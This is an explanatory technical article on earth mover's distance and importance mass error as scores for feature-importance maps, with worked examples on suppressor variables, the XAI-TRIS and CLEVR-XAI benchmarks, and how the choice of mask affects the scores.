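# Earth mover's distance and importance mass error: scoring feature-importance maps against known relevant features

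## Importance maps, synthetic data and the need for a score

Earth mover's distance (EMD) and importance mass error (IME) are two scores for importance maps, which explain a machine-learning model's output for one input. A map gives each input feature a number that should show how much the feature counted towards that output. Both scores compare the map with a set of features that are relevant by construction. IME is the share of the map's total absolute importance that lies outside that set. EMD is the average distance the map's importance would have to move to reproduce the set, divided by the largest distance in the image. For both, lower is better and 0 is perfect.

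The features are mostly pixels. The map for a 64×64-pixel image has 4,096 values and is usually shown as a heat map over the image. Methods that produce such maps are called attribution methods. Gradient methods measure how much the output changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Integrated Gradients adds up these gradients along a straight path from a reference input, often an all-zero image, to the actual input, and multiplies the result by the difference between the two inputs. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) perturbs the input many times, fits a linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as the map. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses the Shapley value from game theory, which credits each feature with its average contribution across all combinations of the other features.

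These procedures measure somewhat different things, so they can return visibly different maps for the same model and image. A user then needs a way to tell which map, if any, is right.

### Why real images give no answer key

A person can outline the dog in a photograph, but the outline does not show which pixels are relevant to the label "dog". Grass, a leash or the lighting may also differ between the classes, and nobody knows by how much. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) write in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* that real datasets offer no access to the true set of important features. Researchers have therefore used substitutes.

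One substitute is to judge by eye whether the map looks plausible. In a well-known case from 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues saw that an attribution method highlighted a photographer's watermark in images that a model was classifying as horses or cars. The watermark was more common in one class, and they concluded that the model was using it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience* (2026), Clark, Oliveira and colleagues recreated the situation in a controlled experiment with photographs of cats and dogs. They trained some networks on data in which 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats carried a watermark, others on data in which half of each class carried it, and others on data with no watermark. On watermarked test images, the attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three cases, so an observer could not have told from the highlighting alone which network had learned the shortcut.

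Another substitute is a faithfulness test such as pixel flipping, which removes the features that the map ranks highest and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. This measures how much the model relies on those features, but it cannot distinguish a feature that carries information about the target from one that only helps the model use other features.

Synthetic data avoid the problem because whoever writes the program that generates the images decides which pixels depend on the class. The list of those pixels is the ground-truth mask, written F+. Drawing the mask still takes some judgement, since a feature can matter on its own or only together with others. Synthetic ground truth is also used with measures other than EMD and IME. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026), for instance, pairs it with a similarity measure and with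 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of information loss between two distributions.

However, a known mask does not by itself make a test demanding. In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2024) criticize most published benchmarks for leaving out any correlation between the object in an image and its background. Real images have such correlations, which can cause serious errors in attribution methods.

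### Suppressor variables

The mechanism needs only two features. Suppose one sensor records a signal s mixed with noise d, and a second sensor records the noise alone:

x1 = s + d

x2 = d

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) introduce the problem with this example in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. The task is to recover the signal s. Signal and noise are independent, so x2 alone carries no information about s, but subtracting it from x1 gives s exactly.

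Suppose s is either +1 or −1, and take a case with s = −1 and d = 1.5. Then x1 = s + d = 0.5 and x2 = d = 1.5. Predicting s from the sign of x1 gives the wrong answer here, but the difference x1 − x2 gives −1, which is correct. The best predictor therefore has weights 1 and −1. Anyone who treats the size of a weight as importance will conclude that the two features matter equally, although x2 is unrelated to s.

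A feature like x2 is a suppressor variable. It has no statistical relation to the target and helps the model only by cancelling noise in another feature. If x1 = 0.5, then either s = 1 and d = −0.5, or s = −1 and d = 1.5, and the value of x2 determines which pair is correct. *cc-Shapley* (2026) treats this as a form of collider bias, in which two independent causes become linked once their common result is fixed.

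In confounding, an outside cause affects both the feature and the target, which creates a real association between them. The watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats is a confounded feature, so it carries information about the label, although the association may vanish in new data. If the same watermark appears on half of each class, it is a suppressor. It then carries no information about the label, but a model may still use it to correct the pixels underneath.

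If the second sensor instead picks up the noise at half strength, so that x2 = 0.5d, the best predictor becomes x1 − 2·x2, and the suppressor has twice the weight of the feature that holds the signal. Keeping only the top-ranked features then does not remove the suppressor, as Wilming and colleagues point out. They derived what a range of methods return for a two-feature problem of this type with Gaussian noise. Plain gradients, LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all give the suppressor non-zero importance whenever the noise in the two features is correlated.

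In the numerical case above, with the equal-strength sensor, Integrated Gradients with a zero reference multiplies each weight by its input and returns 0.5 for x1 and −1.5 for x2. Three quarters of the map's absolute importance therefore falls on x2, the irrelevant feature. SHAP gives the same two values if it treats the features as independent and both average zero. Pixel flipping does not expose the mistake, because removing x2 makes the predictor worse. An attribution method can avoid the mistake by using the covariance of each feature with the predictor's output, which is zero for x2 and positive for x1. This requires statistics of the training data, which the model alone does not supply.

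A map that puts importance on x2 does describe the model correctly, because x2 influences the model. That may be all a user wants, for example when finding out which inputs a model depends on. But people can draw false conclusions from such a map. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021) gives a medical example. A physiological marker indicates a disease, and its baseline level differs between the sexes, while the disease is equally common in both. A good model will use the patient's sex to subtract the right baseline. A clinician who sees high importance on sex may wrongly conclude that sex is a risk factor. The paper therefore proposes a statistical association with the target as a minimum condition for calling a feature important. EMD and IME take much the same approach, counting importance on a suppressor as an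 error however useful the suppressor is to the model.

### How XAI-TRIS images are made

XAI-TRIS, the benchmark of Clark and colleagues, puts this structure in images. Its name comes from the game Tetris, and its signals are T-shaped and L-shaped tetrominoes, each made of four square blocks. Each dataset has 40,000 grey-scale images of 64×64 pixels. A block usually measures 8×8 pixels, so a shape covers 256 of the 4,096 pixels before a slight blur softens its edges.

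The generator first draws a shape according to the class label and then draws a background. It scales the two components to the same overall magnitude across the dataset and mixes them:

image = α · shape + (1 − α) · background

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The background comes in three types. WHITE is Gaussian noise with an independent value at every pixel. CORR is the same noise smoothed with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation is 10 pixels. IMAGENET consists of photographs from the ImageNet database, cropped and converted to greyscale. Pairing each background with each of four scenarios gives twelve datasets.

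| Scenario | What the image contains | What separates the classes |
|---|---|---|
| LIN | One shape at a fixed place, added to the background | T near the top left, or L near the bottom right |
| MULT | The same shapes at the same places, multiplied with the background | As in LIN, but a linear model can no longer solve the task |
| XOR | Both shapes in every image, each added or subtracted | Same sign for both shapes, or opposite signs |
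| RIGID | One shape, shifted at random and rotated in steps of 90 degrees | T or L, wherever it lies |

RIGID uses thinner shapes, with blocks 4 pixels wide, to leave room for more positions. In XOR, the T and the L are each positive as often as negative in both classes, so only their combination indicates the label. A test that examines one pixel at a time would miss both shapes, and *cc-Shapley* raises this objection against one-at-a-time definitions of importance in general. The XAI-TRIS mask still includes both shapes because the generator uses both to encode the class.

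The smoothing in CORR creates the suppressors. In WHITE, the noise at one pixel can't be used to predict the noise at the next, so a pixel outside the shape is of no use to a model. Smoothing replaces each noise value with a weighted average of the values around it, so the averages at two nearby pixels include almost the same values. With a smoothing standard deviation of 10 pixels, and away from the image border, the noise at two pixels has a correlation of about 0.94 when they are 5 pixels apart, 0.78 at 10 pixels and 0.37 at 20.

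In a CORR image, a pixel just inside the shape holds signal plus noise, and a pixel just outside holds nearly the same noise without the signal, as with x1 and x2 earlier. A model can subtract the outer pixel from the inner one to reduce the noise, even though the outer pixel is independent of the class. Misplaced importance in CORR images should therefore tend to fall close to the shape, which is one reason to want a score that accounts for distance. Neighbouring pixels in photographs also resemble each other, so the IMAGENET backgrounds can produce the same effect, though nobody set those correlations by hand.

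### From ranking scores to EMD and IME

Wilming and colleagues published the first benchmark in this line, a linear one, in *Machine Learning* in 2022. Its images measured 8×8 pixels. The signal occupied two blobs, in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor unrelated to the class occupied the upper left and upper right. Any importance assigned to the right half of the image was therefore false.

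The scores at that stage were the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen relevant pixel ranks above a randomly chosen irrelevant one, and the precision at a threshold that excludes at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. Precision was included because a model may use only some of the relevant pixels, so a map should be penalized lightly for omitting relevant pixels and heavily for highlighting irrelevant ones. The same reasoning has shaped later scores. But both measures depend only on how the pixels rank, so a map that puts slightly too much importance on an irrelevant pixel can score the same as one that puts nearly all its importance there. They also ignore distance, so highlighting an irrelevant pixel close to the relevant ones is penalized as much as highlighting one far away.

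Clark and colleagues posted XAI-TRIS in June 2023, and the journal version followed in July 2024 with three scores. Precision is the share of the k highest-ranked pixels that lie in the mask, where k is the size of the mask, so it is still a ranking measure. EMD and importance mass accuracy (IMA) use the importance values themselves. IMA is the share of importance that lies inside the mask, and it closely resembles the relevance mass accuracy that Arras and colleagues introduced in 2022. In XAI-TRIS a perfect score is 1 on all three measures, so the benchmark subtracts the scaled transport distance from 1 to get the EMD score.

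Gjølbye and colleagues reversed both of the newer scores so that they measure error, with 0 as the best value. They reported EMD as the scaled distance itself, without subtracting it from 1, and replaced IMA with IME, which is 1 minus IMA. Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, again subtract the scaled distance from 1 and call the result EMD. Readers comparing papers first have to check which form of EMD each one uses, because an EMD of 0.9 in the 2026 paper is an error of 0.1.

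### The example grid

Both scores are easiest to follow on an image small enough for hand calculation. An 8×8 grid will do. It has the size of the images in the linear benchmark, and also of the XAI-TRIS variant that Clark and colleagues used to study whether removing correlations from the data before training reduces false attribution. Number the rows from the top and the columns from the left, and let the mask be the 2×2 block in rows 1–2, columns 1–2:

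```
      1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
  1   ■ ■ · · · · · ·
  2   ■ ■ · · · · · ·
  3   · · · · · · · ·
  4   · · · · · · · ·
  5   · · · · · · · ·
  6   · · · · · · · ·
  7   · · · · · · · ·
  8   · · · · · · · ·
```

Four of the 64 pixels are relevant. The ground distance for moving importance between two pixels is the straight-line distance between their centres, so neighbours in a row or column are 1 apart. Opposite corners are seven rows and seven columns apart, so the largest distance is δmax = √(7² + 7²) = 7√2, or about 9.90. A map whose importance must move one pixel on average therefore has an EMD of 1/9.90, or about 0.10.

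## Deciding which pixels count as relevant

EMD and IME both compare a map with the ground-truth mask, so changing the mask can change the map's scores. Suppose a map of the example grid spreads its importance evenly over the five pixels that border the 2×2 block to the right, below and diagonally. With the block as the mask, all of the importance lies outside it and IME is 1, the worst possible value. Someone who considers only the block's outline relevant could use those five pixels as the mask instead, and the same map would then have an IME and an EMD of 0.

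### How XAI-TRIS draws its masks

Clark and colleagues count a pixel as relevant if the generator changes it to encode the class. The generator blurs each tetromino with a Gaussian filter (standard deviation 1.5 pixels) before mixing it with the background. In theory the blur spreads a trace of the shape over the whole image, so they cut the shape off where it falls below 5% of its maximum. The mask contains every pixel that remains.

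Along a straight edge, this rule adds about two rows of pixels to the shape. A tetromino that covers 256 pixels before blurring ends up with a mask of roughly 430 pixels, so about 40% of the mask comes from the blur. The mask is also binary, so a pixel in the outer added row counts as much as one in the middle of the shape, even though it has only about 15% of the full signal strength.

In XOR and RIGID, the mask covers whatever shapes the image contains. In LIN and MULT, each image shows only one of the two shapes, a T or an L, and the absence of the L from the bottom right corner identifies the T class as reliably as the T itself does. The mask for these two scenarios therefore includes both positions in every image, about 860 pixels or 21% of the total. A map that highlights only the visible T has an IME of 0 but a positive EMD, because half of the mask receives no importance.

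In XAI-TRIS, a feature may count as important if it is statistically associated with the target or if the generator ties it to the target by construction. In LIN, the association is a shift in a pixel's average value caused by the shape. In MULT, the shape only rescales the background, so with zero-mean noise the average stays the same and the classes differ in the spread of pixel values. In XOR, pixels can qualify only under the second condition, because no single pixel is statistically associated with the class.

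Clark and colleagues also consider a mask that follows the outline of the shape, since a network might recognize a tetromino by its edges. They scored four artificial maps on the 8×8 version of the data. A map that marked only part of the shape did well on EMD, and a map of the outline did worst. A poor EMD score can therefore mean that the model relies on edges and the attribution method correctly shows this.

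### What a change of mask did in CLEVR-XAI

An earlier benchmark shows roughly how large such effects can be. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) tested attribution methods on a network that answers questions about computer-rendered pictures of three to ten solid objects on a grey surface. A typical question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The program that renders the scene can also output exactly which pixels belong to each object.

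For each of 39,761 simple questions about a single object, Arras and colleagues made two masks. One contains only the target object, and the other contains every object in the picture. Their mass accuracy is the same measure as IMA, and their rank accuracy is the same as precision. The table gives the averages for five methods on questions the network answered correctly.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target only | Mass accuracy, all objects | Rank accuracy, target only | Rank accuracy, all objects |
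|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.39 |

LRP passes the network's output score back through the layers, dividing it among the neurons according to their contributions. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Grad-CAM enlarges a coarse map from the last convolutional layer.

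With the target-only mask, LRP has about half the IME of Integrated Gradients (0.15 against 0.29). With the all-objects mask, the two are nearly equal, at 0.04 for LRP and 0.03 for Integrated Gradients. The maps are the same in both comparisons. The gap closes because Integrated Gradients places 26% of its importance on objects other than the target, while LRP places 11% there. Whether placing importance on those objects is a mistake depends on how the network finds the tiny cyan sphere, which may well involve them. Arras and colleagues treat the target-only mask as the main test and the larger one as a weak sanity check.

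Enlarging the mask can never lower a map's mass accuracy, because the mask can only take in more importance, but it can lower rank accuracy. The images have 16,384 pixels, of which the target covers 428 on average and all objects together cover 2,654. With the larger mask, rank accuracy is therefore computed over much more of the ranking, and SmoothGrad's score drops from 0.49 to 0.34.

The size of the target also matters. For targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the mass accuracy of the plain gradient rises from 0.49 to 0.82. Some of this increase may come from easier questions, since other objects are less likely to hide a large target. Even so, an average over images with very different mask sizes is hard to interpret.

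For more complex questions, it is hard to define a single correct mask. For example, a question might pick out a small brown sphere among the shiny objects and then ask about other objects of the same size. The narrowest mask contains the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, a third also includes every shiny object, and the widest covers all objects. Across such questions, as the mask widens, average mass accuracy rises from 0.82 to 0.84, 0.91 and then 0.96 for LRP, and from 0.67 to 0.70, 0.87 and then 0.97 for Integrated Gradients.

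Smaller technical decisions also affect which pixels count as relevant. The network takes images of 128×128 pixels, but the original renderings are 320×480, so Arras and colleagues shrink the masks. They then keep every pixel with a value above zero, which slightly enlarges the objects. They leave shadows out, although they acknowledge that the network could use a shadow to recognize an object's shape.

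### Truth about the data and truth about the model

The main objection to all these masks is that they describe the data, while an importance map is meant to describe a model. A model may use only some of the pixels in the mask, or may use suppressors outside it.

*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* separates these two notions of ground truth and adopts the one based on the model. A feature is then important if it influences the prediction, even through a spurious correlation. To measure the influence, the framework removes one part of the input at a time, such as the wings of a drawn bird, and records the change in the model's output f:

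importance of a part = f(input) − f(input without the part)

In the earlier two-sensor example, the model computes x1 − x2. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 1.5, its output is −1. Setting x1 to zero changes the output to −1.5, so the importance of x1 is 0.5. Setting x2 to zero changes the output to 0.5, so the importance of x2 is −1.5. Integrated Gradients returned exactly these values, so its map is perfect when judged by the model's behaviour, but its IME is 0.75 when scored against a mask that contains only x1.

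A model can also ignore features that the designer meant it to use. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic images with relevant objects both in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training data using only the objects at the edge. A map that correctly left out the centre would not match a mask that included the objects there.

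*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) defends object masks by arguing that the background in its test images does not predict the class. The images show circles, squares and triangles on scenes from *Where's Waldo?*, and any importance assigned to the scene counts as an error. This is a good argument if the mask is meant to describe the data. But it doesn't show that the model ignores the background, because a model can use a suppressor, which doesn't predict the class by itself either.

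#### What users want from a map

The argument for basing masks on the data starts from what importance maps are used for. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) discuss three uses: checking a model and its data, discovering scientific associations, and identifying what to change in the world. They argue that all three depend on the minimum condition described earlier, that a feature marked as important is statistically associated with the target.

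A hiring model's map might show high importance on the applicant's sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and the outcome, or it may be using sex as a suppressor, which would make its output less dependent on sex. A regulator would want to treat these cases differently, but could not tell them apart using a map that only shows what affects the output. Wilming and colleagues point out that people who hear a feature called important often assume it is associated with the target.

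Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a suppressor. In the two-sensor example, if the noise d rises by 1, both readings rise by 1 and the model's output does not change. In this sense the model is insensitive to x2. Removing x2 while keeping x1 fixed changes the output, but it also produces an impossible input. With x1 = 0.5 and x2 = 0, the signal s would have to be 0.5, but s can only be +1 or −1.

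This reply seems strong when the user wants to learn about the world through the model, but weaker when the user cares only about the model. Haufe and colleagues accept this and give the example of a developer who wants to delete unused inputs. The developer needs a list of every input the model uses, including suppressors, so scoring against a mask that omits suppressors would penalize the correct answer.

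#### Accurate models and forgivable omissions

A second defence is to score only models that have learned the task. Clark and colleagues require a test accuracy of at least 80%, and they evaluate maps only for images that every suitable classifier got right. DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, explains in its online catalogue of evaluation methods that such comparisons assume an accurate model follows the intended rationale. It also passes on a recommendation to use only predictions that are both correct and confident.

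An example from CLEVR-XAI shows why the evaluation must exclude questions the network answers incorrectly. The network identified a yellow rubber ball as brown, and every attribution method tested put essentially no importance on the ball. Arras and colleagues concluded from the maps that the network had attended to a nearby brown cylinder. If so, the maps accurately showed what the network had used but still received the worst possible mass accuracy.

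Accuracy is only limited evidence that a model uses the relevant pixels, though. If the generator draws the background independently of the class, a model that beats chance must use at least some of the pixels in the mask. But it can ignore others, as Zhang and colleagues' network does, and it can still use suppressors.

Arras and colleagues looked separately at questions about colour, which the network can answer only from the object itself. LRP's mass accuracy was 0.87 on these questions and 0.85 on all simple questions, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.70 and 0.71. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the target object for other questions too. This evidence is reassuring but indirect, because it comes from the attribution methods being tested.

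Clark and colleagues say that a model may use only some of the pixels in the mask, and that a map of just those pixels should count as equally correct. IME fully meets this condition because it does not depend on how importance is distributed inside the mask, while EMD meets it only in part. Omitted pixels are therefore a manageable problem, especially if a study reports both scores. Suppressors remain a problem, and a reader who wants a pure description of the model should not rely on either score when suppressors are present.

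### Equally accurate models that work differently

A Rashomon set is a group of models that predict about equally well but use different information. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, want explanations to help people choose among such models, for example when one uses a protected attribute such as race and another does not.

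A fixed ideal truth works against this aim. If every model's map has to match the same target, an attribution method scores well by hiding differences between models. Rawal and colleagues call the opposite requirement "model relativism", which they first proposed in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025). They consider image benchmarks especially prone to this problem, because a map can score well for marking the right region whether or not the model used those pixels.

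Rawal and colleagues examine a family of agreement scores that treat a linear model's coefficients as the truth but compare only ranks and signs. In their worked example, one model has coefficients of 0.7 and 0.3 for two features, and a second model with similar predictions has coefficients of 0.5 and 0.3. Any map that gives both features positive importance, and the first more than the second, gets the same score against either model.

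The example partly shows a weakness of ranking scores, since a score that compared magnitudes could tell the two sets of coefficients apart. But the objection still applies to EMD and IME computed against a binary mask. If both features are in the mask, IME is 0 however a map divides the importance between them, and EMD is lowest for an even split, although neither model weights the features evenly. EMD and IME can show whether a map assigns importance only to relevant features, but they are poorly suited to telling one accurate model from another.

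Rawal and colleagues propose an alternative, AXE, that needs no ground truth. For each input, AXE takes the n features the map ranks highest and tries to predict the model's output from these alone, using other inputs with similar values. A good map makes this prediction accurate. They report that AXE detected every case in which a model had been manipulated so that attribution methods hid its use of a protected attribute.

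AXE can disagree with the intervention-based truth on suppressors. In the two-sensor example, the model's output equals s, which is independent of x2. If a map ranks x2 first and n is 1, AXE can predict the output no better than chance, so it would penalize the map, as a data-based mask would.

### Models built by hand

Another approach is to construct the model as well as the data. Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023), in *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, set the weights of a small convolutional classifier themselves. Its first layers detect simple patterns and combine them into "concepts" of 6×6 pixels. Later layers assign a class according to which concepts are present or absent at certain positions. Because they chose every weight, they could trace each class score back to the pixels that produced it.

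On this model, Integrated Gradients placed 93% of its importance on pixels that contributed, for an IME of 0.07. The share was 6% for LIME and 5% for Grad-CAM. The contributing pixels are sparse, so a coarse map such as Grad-CAM's is unlikely to score well.

Some judgement is still needed even here, for example with a class that requires exactly one of two concepts to be present. Brandt and colleagues argue that the ground truth should include both the concept that is present and the one that must be absent. The same reasoning puts the absent shape into the LIN mask. In a follow-up, Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027), in *BEAM*, extend the approach to vision transformers and describe many earlier ground truths as guessed. They also find that attribution methods fail to explain cases where an input belongs to a class because a feature is absent. If that also holds for trained networks,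 maps for LIN images will tend to assign too little importance to the empty half of the mask.

Zhang and colleagues also built networks by hand. The main one has 17 layers and finds the dominant colour in an image by counting pixels. By design, every pixel in the coloured patches affects the output equally. EMD treats all pixels in a mask as equally relevant, and this is a rare case in which that assumption holds exactly.

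Hand-built models are less realistic than trained ones, as Brandt and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 paper. Zhang and colleagues therefore present their networks as a sanity check. A method that fails on a model with known inner workings is suspect everywhere, but one that passes may still fail on a trained network. Hand-built models also don't settle the disagreement over suppressors. Someone who wrote the rule x1 − x2 by hand would still have to decide whether x2 belongs in the mask.

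### Four definitions for tabular data

In tables there is no visible shape to suggest a mask, so the definition of importance has to do all the work. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, simulate data to test how well different models recover the importance of variables. They distinguish four definitions, which refer to the best possible predictor rather than to a particular fitted model:

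- **Structural importance** is a yes-or-no matter: does the best prediction from all variables depend on this one?
- **Marginal importance** is the reduction in prediction error when the variable is used alone, compared with predicting a constant.
- **Conditional importance** is the further reduction when the variable joins all the others.
- **Shapley importance** averages the reduction over all the orders in which the variables could be added.

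They illustrate the differences with two independent standard normal variables, Z and W, and a target equal to their product plus noise, Y = ZW + ε. A third variable, Q, is a proxy that has a correlation of ρ with Z but plays no part in producing Y. The following values are for ρ = 0.8, with squared error as the measure.

| Definition | Z | W | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | yes | yes | no |
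| Marginal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

No variable is useful alone, because the sign of Y depends on Z and W together. Q adds nothing once Z and W are known. But if only W is known, Q stands in for Z and reduces the error by ρ² = 0.64, so it receives a positive Shapley value. In a simpler problem with Y = Z + ε, the marginal importance of Q would also be 0.64, while its conditional importance would still be 0.

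Suppose an attribution method returns the exact Shapley values. Its IME is 0.11 if the mask contains only Z and W, and 0 if the mask also includes Q. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen state that giving a proxy shared Shapley credit is not an error, so the positive IME would come from a mismatch between the method and the mask.

They recommend choosing the definition to suit the decision. Structural importance helps decide whether a variable belongs in the prediction at all. Marginal importance is useful for screening variables or judging a cheap measurement that may have to be used alone. Conditional importance helps decide whether one more measurement is worth collecting. Shapley importance fits cases where several correlated measurements reflect the same thing and credit has to be divided among them.

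The XAI-TRIS mask that Clark and colleagues use contains the pixels that the generator changes to encode the class. None of the four definitions gives this mask in every case. In XOR images with correlated noise, marginal importance would exclude both tetrominoes along with the suppressors around them, and the other three definitions would include all of these pixels.

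## Computing importance mass error

With a mask in hand, computing IME takes two sums and a division. Let s_i be the importance that the map gives to pixel i. Then:

IME = 1 − (sum of |s_i| over all i in F+) / (sum of |s_i| over all i)

The fraction is IMA. The vertical bars denote absolute values, so IME ignores whether a pixel's importance is positive or negative. Negative importance usually means that the pixel counted against the model's output.

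Here is the upper left quarter of a map for the example grid. All other pixels have an importance of 0.

```
       1   2   3   4
  1    5   3   1  -1
  2   -2   2   1  -1
  3    1  -1   0   0
  4    1  -1   0   0
```

The absolute values in the 2×2 block add up to 5 + 3 + 2 + 2 = 12. The eight non-zero pixels outside it add another 8, for a total of 20. The block therefore holds 60% of the mass, and IME = 1 − 12/20 = 0.4.

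Coding the printed formulas literally can give the wrong IME. Gjølbye and colleagues number the pixels in the numerator's sum from 1 to |F+|, the size of the mask. Read literally, this selects the first four pixels of the array, here the left half of row 1, and gives an IME of 0.5. Clark and colleagues index the sum similarly and omit the absolute values, although the maps they score are already absolute-valued. In the map above, the positive and negative values outside the block cancel, so signed sums would give 8/8 and a perfect IME of 0.

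### The same measure under other names

Researchers have introduced this measure several times in slightly different forms. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) equates relevance mass accuracy, the name used in CLEVR-XAI, with attribution localisation, which Kohlbrenner and colleagues proposed in 2020, but the two are guaranteed to agree only on maps without negative values.

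**Relevance mass accuracy** has the same formula as IMA, but Arras and colleagues apply it to maps they have already made non-negative. Their images are in colour, so each pixel starts with three importance values. They tried ten ways of merging the three and reported the best one for each attribution method. For mass accuracy, the best was generally a sum of squares, which gives large values extra weight, so most of their mass accuracies are computed from squared importance.

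**Attribution localisation** is the version in Quantus, a widely used toolkit of evaluation measures. *Locally Testing Model Detections for Semantic Global Concepts* (2024) describes it as the positive importance inside the mask divided by all positive importance. Quantus can take absolute values of the map first, which makes the result equal to IMA. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) skips that step for all but one of its measures, so its localisation scores can differ from IMA when a map has negative values.

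The **energy-based pointing game** comes from *Score-CAM* (2019). In the original pointing game, a map scores a hit if its highest pixel lies in a box drawn around the object. The energy-based version instead measures the share of the map's total importance that lies in the box. A box is less precise than a mask because it can include pixels outside the object. The T and L tetrominoes, for example, each fill only four of the six blocks in their bounding box, so importance on the other two would count as correct. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) avoids this by using pixel-exact masks. It prefers the energy-based version because a randomly placed peak would land in the box in about 60% of its test images, so the original game has little ability to distinguish good maps from bad ones.

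*Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) uses the same name for a score computed on maps first rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Rescaling makes no difference if a map's lowest value is already 0, but otherwise it gives positive importance to pixels that had none. On 1,000 ImageNet images, the paper reports a share of 51% for the Score-CAM method, while the *Score-CAM* paper reports more than 60%. The rescaling may not be the cause, since the two papers may also have used different images, but the figures are clearly not comparable.

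**Off-support mass**, which Yasenov and Adams-Cohen report for tabular data, equals IME, not 1 minus IME. The "support" is the set of variables whose true importance is above zero. In their scenarios with 200 observations and 50 variables, they saved computing time by estimating conditional importance for only 10 of the 30 irrelevant variables, which can lower the result. Suppose the relevant variables hold 70 units of importance in total and each irrelevant one holds 1. IME would be 30/100 = 0.30 with all 30 irrelevant variables, but 10/80, or about 0.13, with only ten.

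Applied to the map above, with the block as the mask, the different treatments of the values give very different errors:

| Values that enter the sums | Inside the block / total | Error (1 minus the share) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute (IME) | 12/20 | 0.40 |
| Signed | 8/8 | 0 |
| Positive only | 10/14 | 0.29 |
| Squared | 42/50 | 0.16 |
| Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | 16/136 | 0.88 |

### Omissions cost nothing

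IME depends only on how much of the mass lies in the mask. Moving the eight outside values to the opposite corner of the grid, or moving all 12 units in the block onto one of its pixels, would leave it at 0.4. A map with all its importance on the pixel in row 1, column 1 has an IME of 0, the same as a map that covers the block evenly.

This is deliberate, because a model may need only some of the relevant pixels. Precision and EMD both penalize a map that shows only those pixels, which is why Clark and colleagues added IMA. Arras and colleagues object on similar grounds to intersection over union, a standard measure in object detection. It divides the area shared by the highlighted region and the mask by the total area they cover. The one-pixel map would get 1/4, even if the model really used nothing else. Gjølbye and colleagues write that omissions should be "largely ignored", and IME ignores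 them completely.

A low IME does not show whether the model ignored the missing pixels or the attribution method overlooked them. If the model uses all four pixels of the block, the one-pixel map describes the model poorly but still scores 0.

Perfect scores also produce ties. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) uses a related score, the share of positive importance that falls in the correct part of a composite image. In one of its tests, all the methods that pass a signal backwards through the network scored perfectly, so the paper ranked the tied maps by the total importance in the correct part.

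#### Why hedging never helps

An attribution method does not know the mask. Suppose that pixel i belongs to it with probability q_i, and that the map gives pixel i a share p_i of its total mass. For any fixed mask, IME is 1 minus the sum of the shares inside it, which makes it linear in the shares. Its expected value is then:

expected IME = 1 − (sum of p_i · q_i over all i)

The sum is a weighted average of the probabilities, so it can't exceed the largest one. The lowest expected IME is therefore 1 minus the largest q_i, and a map reaches it by putting all its mass on the pixel with that probability. If several pixels tie for the largest q_i, the map can divide its mass among them in any way without changing the expected IME.

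Suppose the relevant block is in the upper left corner of the grid with probability 0.6 and in the lower right corner with probability 0.4. A map that puts all its mass on a single pixel in the upper left has an expected IME of 0.4. A map that splits its mass 60 to 40 between the two corners, to match the probabilities, has an expected IME of 1 − (0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4) = 0.48. IME is therefore improper in the statistical sense, meaning that an honest report of one's uncertainty can score worse than an overconfident one.

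Uncertainty about the mask's border also favours narrow maps. If the block covers either columns 1–2 or columns 2–3, column 2 is relevant either way, so a map confined to column 2 (in rows 1–2) is sure to score 0. Similarly, importance placed in the middle of a tetromino adds no error, wherever one draws the blurred edge.

In three of the four XAI-TRIS scenarios, the mask is the same in every image, so a constant map with one well-chosen pixel would have an IME of 0 across the whole dataset without any reference to the model. This would not work in the fourth scenario, RIGID, because the shapes move. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* warns more generally that a method that favours the foreground regardless of what the model does will score well on all such measures.

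This matters little for methods designed without IME in mind, but tuning a method's settings to minimize IME would favour maps with a few bright pixels. Gjølbye and colleagues tune on EMD and report IME alongside it, which seems better.

### How precision differs

Precision depends only on which pixels rank highest. In the map at the start of this section, the top four pixels are exactly the four in the block, so precision is 1. IME is 0.4 because the eight pixels outside the block together hold 40% of the mass, even though none of them ranks in the top four.

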